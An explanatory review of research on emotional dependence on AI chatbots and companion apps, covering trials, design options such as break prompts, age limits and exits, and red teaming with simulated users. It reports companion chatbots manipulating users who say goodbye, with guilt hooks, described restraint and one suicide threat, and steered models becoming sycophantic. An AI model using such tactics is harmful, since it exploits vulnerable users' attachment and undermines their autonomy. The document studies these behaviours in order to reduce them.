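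Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each person's ratings changed. For 23% of participants, separation distress grew while the chatbot's appeal fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. This pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people given a relationship-seeking chatbot and 21% of those given a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional person for every 23 given the relationship-seeking version. When people also used that version for emotional conversations, as most users of companion apps presumably do, there was one additional person for every 11.

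The one-in-11 result is fairly strong (p = 0.002). The one-in-23 result is borderline (p = 0.025), because the researchers tested only for an increase. The profile describes two ratings that moved in opposite directions over four weeks. This is a warning sign at most, and neither figure is a count of people who lost friends or stopped trusting their own judgement.

Repeated use also seems to matter. Among the people who had only one session, those who used a relationship-seeking chatbot were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than those who used a relationship-avoiding one.

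### Memory

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because they expect familiarity to speed up attachment. The steering trial gives this proposal little support. Access to earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot and mostly did not affect attachment, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations, those who had the feature gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those who didn't.

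One possible explanation is that a warm manner makes people feel known. People rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 13.2 points higher for remembering them, even when the chatbots had no memory.

Two years of shared history with a companion is different from four weeks of summaries. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt that her companion genuinely cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. A cap on memory might therefore help long-term users, but it would also reduce safety, because a model without memory can't detect that the same person has cancelled on their sister three times this month. On current evidence, a provider would do better to reduce relationship-seeking first.

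### Voice and topic

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran the 28-day trial of 981 people that produced the shift in preferences from humans to AI (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomised the topic of conversation and whether people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

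Voice made people talk for longer. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16. But for the same amount of use, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The difference in dependence was largest for the engaging voice group, at an estimated 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages shrank with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

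Voice led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time spent hides any harm that voice does by lengthening use. Participants also chose how long to talk. Those who talked longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for how they started out, but this could be because people who were having a bad month talked more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all was good or bad for people.

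In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who had personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so a provider can't assume that keeping a chatbot to practical matters will make it safe. The steering trial seems to conflict with this, since emotional conversations there raised reliance by 8.6 points. But its comparison group debated UK politics, whereas the comparison group in the MIT and OpenAI trial could choose personal topics. The results also depend on what is measured, since the personal group in the MIT and OpenAI trial was less dependent but its preferences moved furthest towards AI.

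The two trials also found different effects of warmth. An engaging voice didn't increase dependence, but a relationship-seeking model increased attachment. One plausible reason is that sounding lively is a milder form of warmth than claiming feelings or a personal history. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* advises against generalising from its results.

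### Replies to goodbyes

A good place to look for engagement-driven design is the chatbot's response when a user says goodbye, because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking how often users say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

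Researchers audited six companion apps. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges with a companion, 200 times per app. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative: 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time.

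The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, tempting the user with something they would miss by leaving, and describing physical restraint, as in "*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave*". The audit doesn't show that anyone designed these lines. They could come from engagement training, fiction in the training data or the way users write characters. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had openly trained on conversation length two years earlier.

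To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 and stayed 98 seconds. All five tactics tested increased engagement. Curiosity and anger explained much of the increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

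In a further experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an existing bond. An extra minute and a half is a small harm, but someone who is attached could face the same pressure every day, and companions can apply much stronger pressure. When one woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* tried to end the relationship, her companion's reply included "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". The reply scared her enough that she didn't want to try another companion.

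### What a designer can change, and what it costs

The most far-reaching decision is what to reward. Shi and colleagues argue that regulation should separate emotional support from engagement metrics entirely, and Chai's results suggest that companies might lose less than they fear by giving up at least one such metric, conversation length. In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared reward models with different targets. Choosing replies that kept people talking made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%. Choosing replies that users didn't ask to regenerate, a rough sign of satisfaction, made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Aiming for both raised retention by 30%, which isn't clearly better than 25% given margins of about 4.5 points on each figure. The chatbot was a small 2023 model, so a provider would need to repeat the test.

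A provider could also collect ratings after a month of use, once the novelty has worn off, but this would slow releases. Meta released eight versions in about nine months, and waiting an extra month for each would nearly halve that pace.

Making a chatbot seek a relationship less mainly worsens first impressions. An 11-point disadvantage in the first session matters a great deal if people are trying several apps in one evening, and it would hurt companion apps most, since they sell the relationship itself. A general assistant has less to lose, because relationship-seeking didn't make the chatbot any more helpful. It may also benefit from a model that seeks a relationship less, which should be more willing to disagree. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. But using a steering vector requires access to the model's internals. A small company that rents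 its model from a larger one usually has to rely on written instructions, which are easier for users to override.

Personas are harder to deal with. Meta cut the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%, which most users will welcome, but it also means that a character written to be possessive will stay possessive. The companion that threatened suicide was a character of this kind, which another user had based on a figure from a book. A provider can forbid certain behaviour for every character, such as threats of self-harm or jealousy of real partners, though some users will complain when their companion breaks role. It can also send unprompted messages only to users who ask for them. Neither Meta nor Chai gives a figure for what such messages are worth.

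Goodbyes are the easiest thing to fix, because a provider can have the chatbot say goodbye and stop. Some companies might do this out of self-interest. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people either a neutral or a manipulative farewell from an invented company's chatbot. Those who saw the chatbot claim to be hurt or describe restraining the user were much more inclined than the neutral group to quit the app and to say that the company should be liable. But the "one more thing" hook, which had been the most effective at keeping people, produced no detectable backlash. Market pressure may therefore remove the crudest tactics but not this one.

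### Would cooler chatbots fail lonely people?

Critics could object that warmth helps people who have nobody else, and that these people would lose most if providers reduced it. Some evidence supports this concern. In the steering trial, people's mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better with relationship-seeking chatbots. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to their chatbot at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that this lack of empathy may be connected with the problems they saw among the neutral voice's heavy users.

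But after a month, relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness or social connection, and the improvement in mood had shrunk. People who discussed their emotions every day ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, apparently because the politics group had improved. The emotional conversations may therefore mainly have failed to help people, rather than directly harming them.

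These are averages across UK adults in general, so they could hide a real benefit to the loneliest. The steering vector also increased humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user all together, although a designer could separate them. The trial therefore can't show whether a chatbot that listens kindly but never claims to miss anyone would cause the same distress. The engaging voice is a hint that it might not, and Flourish shows that an app can offer support and still let people leave. A provider that wants to help lonely users could test that combination with them for longer than a month and count how often they see their friends.

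## Design choices: reminders, breaks and limits on use

Reducing a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour means changing the model or its instructions. A provider can also leave the chatbot's character unchanged and instead display notices, interrupt long sessions, cap hours of use, exclude children, involve parents or make it easier to leave. These measures are fairly cheap to add, and an outsider can check that they exist. It is much less clear whether they reduce over-dependence, because hardly anyone has tested them.

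### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A Character.AI spokesperson told Gizmodo that each chat has "prominent disclaimers" that a character is not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. New York requires companion apps to repeat such a notice at least every three hours, according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. In theory, people who remember they are not talking to a person will feel less close to the chatbot and depend on it less.

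Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that they start from studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. These people learn nothing new from a reminder. People also often confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder might even strengthen the attachment.

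Their more serious worry is about isolated users. Some take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, and a timed notice brings that sadness back while they are seeking support. The researchers warn that, in the most extreme case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

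Two studies of Reddit posts support parts of this argument. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as likely to be by teenagers. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion before an update made its replies cooler and more distant. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected and grieved. However, that update changed the companion's whole manner, a much bigger shock than a line of text from the company.

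The strongest objection to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is that two of their claims are in tension. If a reminder has no effect because users already know the fact, it shouldn't make them confide more or feel lonelier either. If it does have an effect, by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, it could weaken an attachment as well as cause pain. How human a companion seems also appears to affect how users respond to losing it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely when they lost it. In the steering-vector trial, chatbots that behaved less like a person caused less separation distress. But that trial changed the chatbot's behaviour, and a reminder may have little effect if the chatbot keeps claiming to have missed the user.

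Reminders may also help people who are losing track of what is real, such as the Reddit user who sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened offline or in a chat. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see such reminders, so neither side has direct evidence. A large provider could easily run one, since companies such as Meta already run A/B tests on their users. It could compare no reminder, a timed reminder, and a timed reminder that pauses when a user is distressed, then ask people months later about their mood and how often they see friends. Until someone does this, a plain notice at the start of a conversation seems safer, where the law allows it, than one that interrupts a distressed user.

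### Break prompts

A break prompt interrupts a long session to make the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August 2025. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is clearly labelled as a way to stop. The announcement doesn't specify how long a session must last to trigger the prompt or how many people take the break. As with reminders, there seems to be no published experiment on break prompts for chatbots.

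The trigger is probably the weakest part of the design. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, frequent and growing use was a better sign of dependence than long sessions. Someone who opens the app thirty times a day for five minutes might never see the prompt, while a programmer working in long sessions would see it every afternoon. A provider could instead show the prompt when someone's visits rise well above their own past average. This would still flag some people who are just busy, but an unnecessary pop-up is a minor inconvenience.

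Even a well-timed break reminder may not address why people return to a chatbot, because it interrupts the session without changing the validation they get there. Respondents who considered themselves dependent said that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while other respondents reported almost no effect.

A company can offer break prompts and still pursue engagement targets. OpenAI says that less time in the product often means the product worked, but the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A user who accepts every break and comes back compulsively each morning would count as a success by the return measure.

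### Daily caps and two weeks without AI

A daily cap closes the chat once a user has spent a set number of hours on it. It should help by freeing time for sleep, schoolwork and other people, although users can get around it by switching to another app.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment in which people gave up AI assistants altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI for either 14 days or one day. Having the control group abstain for a day made the two groups' experiences more alike, which should reduce the influence of participants' expectations. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent during the ban.

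Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.028), a small effect roughly equal to moving from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016), though only 442 people answered that survey. During the experiment, the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Working time, mood and general well-being showed no detectable change.

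Some participants said they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. But only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned this, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the researchers adjusted for this statistically. Around a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the ban at some point, so the measured effect was probably smaller than that of full abstinence.

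The most relevant finding for a provider considering limits may be that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the number of minutes they normally spent on AI each day made no difference. A cap on minutes may therefore limit the wrong thing. It would also leave much of the displacement in place, because two hours a day is more than enough time to ask a chatbot everything one might have asked a colleague.

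The results are much less informative about over-dependence. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore suggests that practical use can displace human contact. This is a concern for general assistants because those conversations contain nothing emotional for a provider to detect. The experiment can't show what happens when someone loses a chatbot they love. Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded many people who would have found stopping hardest. Zhao and colleagues would rather have assistants that encourage people to deal with one another, and they don't recommend abstinence as a remedy.

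### Age limits

Character.AI went furthest in restricting use. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first capped their chat time at two hours a day, planned to lower the cap over the following weeks, and promised tools for making videos and stories with the characters instead. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In giving this reason, it conceded that filtering out sexual or violent material doesn't remove the risk of attachment.

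To enforce an age limit, a platform has to know which users are under age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes the platform's enforcement as weak because users could easily sign up with a false age. Character.AI announced a new age-assurance system along with the ban, but stronger checks create a privacy problem. One 20-year-old quoted in Futurism's *Big Changes* refused to give a chatbot site an identity document. A user in the 2026 Reddit study left a platform after it asked for a face scan.

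Teenagers disagreed about the ban. One wrote on the Character.AI forum that they had tried and failed to quit, and that losing the app was "for the better". Others in the Reddit study wanted platforms to block sexual content but keep the comfort and creative play, and one had been using the app to manage their mental health. No published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access, so it isn't known whether they spent the time with friends or on another chatbot.

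### Parental controls

Parental controls keep the chatbot available but let an adult change how it works. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* sets out controls for users aged 13 and over. A parent links their account to the teenager's by email and can turn off features such as memory and chat history. Rules for age-appropriate replies are on by default. The parent also receives an alert if the system detects acute distress, and can then talk to the child about it.

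These alerts are for emergencies, so a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends may never trigger one. The announcement doesn't mention any report on habits. The controls also depend on parents knowing that their child uses a chatbot. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that teenagers rarely disclose their use at home and that parents overestimate the existing safeguards. OpenAI gives no evidence that the controls reduce dependence.

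A parent may also respond by suddenly taking the chatbot away. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* describes a 14-year-old Florida boy who had fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother took away his phone to punish him for misbehaving at school, and he became despondent. After he died by suicide, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't establish what caused his death, but providers that let parents shut off access should also explain that a child may need support afterward.

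### Grief when a chatbot disappears

Providers have caused this kind of loss on a much larger scale. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "lobotomized". When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o off the standard menu, which one user experienced as an unwanted breakup. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

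To find out what makes such losses worse, Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed posts from five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. People who thought a change might be reversible tended to get stuck trying to repair their companion. Those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure, though this may be partly because people leave when they are ready. Still, one married man who uninstalled his app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world wrote that he felt empty and broken afterwards.

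A provider judging a limit has to consider the grief it causes as well as the hours it removes. That grief doesn't prove the limit was wrong, since people may also miss a harmful habit they give up. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed Character.AI's ban, but she warned that children might feel as if a best friend had died, and she asked California's health department to alert parents. KQED reports that the department had not said whether it would.

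### How teenagers stop

The 2025 study by Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues offers some clues about what helps. It examined 318 posts on the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17, all written between January 2023 and April 2025, before the ban. The researchers found four themes in what teenagers wrote about cutting down or quitting:

| What the post described | Posts | Share of 318 |
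|---|---|---|
| Realising that use was doing harm | 40 | 12.6% |
| Asking other users how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Having more contact with people | 18 | 5.7% |
| Finding the chatbot too censored | 17 | 5.4% |

The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "quit", so these shares don't apply to teenagers in general. Asking for advice also doesn't mean that a poster stopped using the app. Many described deleting it and reinstalling it, often when they felt low.

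The most encouraging accounts come from several teenagers who lost the urge to chat once they were spending time with friends or had started dating, without deliberately trying to quit. This fits the idea that the chatbot was meeting a need that nothing else met. If so, removing the chatbot would leave that need unmet.

Stricter filters also led some teenagers to quit, including one who left when the filter began to block even hugs. Others responded to restrictions by looking for a similar app or grieving for a lost character, so making a product deliberately dull could be risky.

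### Planned ways to leave

A planned exit starts when the user decides to cut down or stop. Namvarpour and colleagues proposed three options in 2026: a pause that blocks new messages without deleting anything, a reset that erases selected memories, and an export of the user's history. The chatbot should show no jealousy or distress. The aim is to let people leave without guilt or having to destroy something they value.

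Guilt can keep people talking to a chatbot when they want to stop. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt responsible for their companion's emotional well-being. Politeness can have the same effect. De Freitas and colleagues examined how people replied to chatbots' manipulative farewells and found that 42.8% answered politely. A button that closes the chat without producing a reply from the chatbot would avoid this problem.

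But because a pause is reversible, it may conflict with closure. The Reddit evidence suggests that people who think they can get a companion back find it harder to move on. Users could also rebuild the same character elsewhere from an exported history. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that more ownership might intensify attachment, and nobody has yet tested their proposal. A pause probably suits someone who wants to use the chatbot less, while someone who wants to quit may do better with permanent deletion after a short period in which they can change their mind.

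### Phasing in a limit

If a provider has to impose a limit, it should announce a firm date and explain the reason. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice, publicised the change on several channels and listed other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, told KQED that the daily cap was better than stopping abruptly, but that users should have been weaned off more slowly.

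The same cap affects people very differently. One teenager in the 2025 study reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. If most of that was chatting, a two-hour daily cap would remove about 84% of it on the first day, while someone who chats for 90 minutes a day would be unaffected. A provider could instead start from each person's current use and lower their limit by a quarter every week, which would bring the heaviest user below two hours a day in seven weeks. That rate is only an illustration, and a slower schedule prolongs exposure. If a chatbot is encouraging self-harm or sexualising a child, the provider should stop those conversations immediately and focus on supporting the user afterwards.

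The companion's manner should stay the same as the user's hours with it are reduced, because users can experience sudden coldness as rejection. The company itself should tell users about the limit, since a character trained to comfort people may make promises that nobody can keep. *The Grief Nobody Counted*, by rawveg, relays reporting by Rest of World that a Chinese student cried every day for a week before her companion on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao shut down, and that the companion had promised to find a way back.

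Human support should begin before the limit takes effect. Torney wanted Character.AI to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence. Some teenagers reportedly drifted away from chatbots after making friends, so the provider could also offer practical help with meeting people, such as finding a local club. It should also keep checking on users for several weeks after the cut-off, when Halpern expects them to be vulnerable.

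The provider can also use a gradual rollout to collect the missing evidence. If it randomly chooses which accounts start the reduction first, those still waiting form a comparison group. Surveys of both groups could show whether the limit leads people to spend more time with friends or just makes them miserable, and the provider could change the schedule before applying it to everyone else.

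## Red teaming and release tests

In a gradual rollout, the evidence comes from real users, some of whom may be harmed before the provider learns anything. Before release, people or programs can simulate users instead, first in open-ended red teaming and then in a release test with fixed cases. Someone then has to weigh the results against the company's other goals for the launch.

### Inventing a user

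A simulated user is a language model playing a person. Testers should first describe what that person initially wants from the chatbot, who else is in their life, and how they react when the chatbot suggests talking to somebody else. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) describes four such adults, including Jamie, a 22-year-old student who asks for help with homework, and Ray, a 58-year-old widower who starts with small talk. None of the four begins by looking for a companion, because attachment to a chatbot mostly grows out of ordinary use.

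*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) uses high-, medium- and low-vulnerability versions of each user profile, so testers can check whether a chatbot behaves differently towards someone who is struggling. It also tests the chatbot in roles that a real product might give it, such as "Sister Lucy", an emotional-support companion for adolescents, because a model that avoids emotional closeness by default may stop doing so when a company instructs it to play an older sister.

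Language models can draft the profiles, but a clinician should check them. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) describes a test of Replika for which three models wrote candidate profiles of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or an incel identity, and a clinical psychologist chose the best. The simulator then filled in standard questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range. This confirms that a model can play a textbook patient, but someone sliding into over-dependence may have no diagnosis, so a provider also needs profiles of people who would score as healthy.

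### Keeping the conversation believable

Simulated users may need guidance during a conversation as well as a profile. In pilot runs for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), simulated users with only a profile either turned hostile immediately or stayed emotionally flat. The remedy was to tell the simulator what to do at each stage of the conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses planned steering points for a similar purpose. Before each message, the simulator writes a short private plan based on the chatbot's last reply and the next steering point. Five experts, who didn't know which chatbot was involved, then rated how realistic the simulated users were.

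Simulated users also drift out of character. Juneja and Lomidze therefore added a second model to check each message before Replika received it. This model scored the message from 0 to 1 based on the persona's voice, the topic and the recent conversation. If the score was below 0.8, the simulator tried again, up to twice.

Simulated users first exchanged stories with Replika about family, work and friends, 40 exchanges in total, because a companion app can behave differently with a stranger. They then raised risky subjects for up to 15 turns per scenario. A grading model judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, and the share rose to 62.5% when a persona with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food. Curiosity or caring was the main emotion in about 60% of replies, and disapproval was nearly absent. Most of these scenarios concern acute dangers, but a companion that is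 often curious and rarely disapproves could also be bad for someone who is withdrawing from everyone else.

Forty exchanges are still a poor approximation of months of use. The CoMPASS simulator can write as if time has passed between messages, but nothing has happened in between. A provider could test its own product more realistically by keeping one account open with memory on and running a session for each day of a simulated month. Leaving memory on matters because it made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

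### What happened when simulated users got attached

CoMPASS, published in November 2026, is one of the few simulated-user systems that focus on attachment. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user. In a control condition, the user doesn't form a bond with the chatbot. In the others, Claude is instructed to play a user with a deep psychological need to escalate by treating the chatbot as a person, expressing attachment to it, depending on it, or doing all three. An attached user first thanks the chatbot for more than its usefulness, then expresses a genuine connection, and eventually treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life.

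The user keeps escalating even if the chatbot pushes back. Each conversation ends after 12 exchanges, or sooner if the chatbot refuses so firmly that continuing would be implausible or accepts so completely that the user has nothing left to escalate.

The test produced 800 conversations, covering four personas, five conditions and eight models, with five repeats of each combination. Two language models graded each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond) on seven signals, including whether the reply presented the chatbot as a substitute for people. By the main grader's scores, six of the eight models reinforced the bond significantly more when users escalated in all three ways than in the control condition. Models from the same company behaved much alike, with larger differences between companies. Singh and colleagues say this suggests that training choices matter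 more than model size, which would mean that providers can fix the problem.

The two graders' rank correlation, which is 1 when both put everything in the same order, was 0.80 across all conversations, mostly because both could tell a clingy model from a reserved one. They agreed much less within a single model's conversations, where the average correlation was only 0.47. They also reached different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect.

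Both graders ranked the eight models in the same order, so the test is useful for choosing between models. But a provider that wants to know whether its own model gives way under pressure needs a better grader. The same model was the main grader and played the user, so the two roles could share blind spots.

### Why a simulated user can't get attached

CoMPASS instructs the user to act as if they are becoming attached to the chatbot, so the test can show how the chatbot responds to growing attachment but not whether it would have caused it.

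Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmoAgent*, tried to measure the effect on the user. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, and filled in clinical questionnaires before and after ten-round conversations with popular Character.AI characters. Counting any increase, even of one point, depression scores rose in 34.4% of conversations in one chat style and 44.8% in the other, and delusion scores rose in more than 90% of conversations in both styles. A rise of five points out of 27 on the depression questionnaire is clinically meaningful. With the character Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, depression scores rose that much in 29.2% of conversations in one style and in none in the other.

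The comparison between styles shows that the same character can be much harsher in one setting than in another, but the percentages themselves mean little. They are based on GPT-4o reading each chat and predicting how a patient would answer the questionnaires. The depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, which ten rounds of chat can hardly have changed. Delusion scores rise almost every time, but they might rise after any conversation, and a comparison with a deliberately harmless chatbot would show whether they do.

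Simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform and lacking in realistic frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found simulated users easier to satisfy than real ones. On practical tasks, this makes chatbots look better than they are. In tests for over-dependence, it could make them look better or worse. A cooperative simulated user may accept advice to phone a friend that would irritate a real user into switching apps, while a simulated user told to escalate will never take that advice.

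More realistic simulators wouldn't remove the main obstacle. Over-dependence involves what people do when they aren't chatting, and simulated users have no free time or relationships outside the chat. It can also take time to develop. In the steering-vector trial, people's distress at separation built up over four weeks. A provider can use simulated users to find many bad replies cheaply, but it has to study real people to learn how those replies affect them.

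### Human testers and how to protect them

Human testers sometimes reveal attachment by accident. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a new voice mode in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The same words from a simulated user would not have been evidence of attachment.

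People can also play invented users. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), three testers acted as an anxious schoolgirl and a depressed college student on five platforms, improvising from written profiles. To keep one conversation from affecting another, they used separate accounts and left questions about crises until last. When they first rated the same conversations, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60. It rose to 0.81 after they discussed their differences and clarified the instructions, so a practice round is worth running before any scores count.

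User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot helps people, because they can like one that doesn't. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients rated Character.AI highly but had many bad outcomes. One clinician recognised the pattern from the start of their own career, when clients had liked them without getting better. Clinicians notice patterns like this that a score can hide, and they can explain to a product team what a likeable but unhelpful listener does wrong.

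People who have been over-dependent on a chatbot can point out things that clinicians miss, such as the exact reply that kept them up until three in the morning. But the work could harm them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that red teamers have to act out harmful content as well as read it, often without adequate pay or psychological support, and that hardly anyone has studied the effect on their mental health. The paper focuses on people who face stereotypes and argues that companies should treat them as experts, not as interchangeable crowdworkers. Former heavy users of companion apps deserve the same treatment, and they also risk being drawn back in by the test itself. Paying them to write profiles and review transcripts would be safer than having them chat with a companion for weeks.

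The consent form printed in *Do No Harm* (2026) is a reasonable minimum for reviewers. Under its terms, participation is voluntary, reviewers can withdraw at any time without penalty, they don't have to disclose personal experiences, and all the conversations are synthetic. Testers who chat with the bot themselves also need limits on their hours, someone to talk to afterwards, and an easy way to refuse a persona.

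### From a finding to a fix

A red team's finding is usually a transcript in which the chatbot did something wrong. To fix the problem, the provider has to check that it recurs, decide which rule the reply broke and write examples of a better reply. The provider can then retrain the model and run the same conversations again.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes three rounds of red teaming for its voice models. The first began before the models had any safety training, and early findings led OpenAI to prioritize emotional reliance, along with sexual content and self-harm. Two more rounds followed as the safeguards improved, and OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust.

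Retesting with the same conversations can make a fix look better than it is, because the model may have learned those conversations and little else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half of the prompts used to test whether the model can be tricked into giving dangerous help come from an automated attacker that played no part in producing training data. A provider could do the same with simulated users by training on conversations with Jamie and Ray and testing with personas not used in training.

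### OpenAI's emotional reliance scores

A provider can turn known failures into a release test. OpenAI builds its test for emotional reliance from difficult conversations in which earlier models gave poor replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), many of these conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from older models, so the new model has to break an established pattern. A grading model checks each response against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of responses that don't violate it.

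In the best-known result, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the version released on 3 October scored 0.976. The table adds later results for emotional reliance. Scores are comparable only within a row because each row uses a different set of cases.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult text conversations, August and October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
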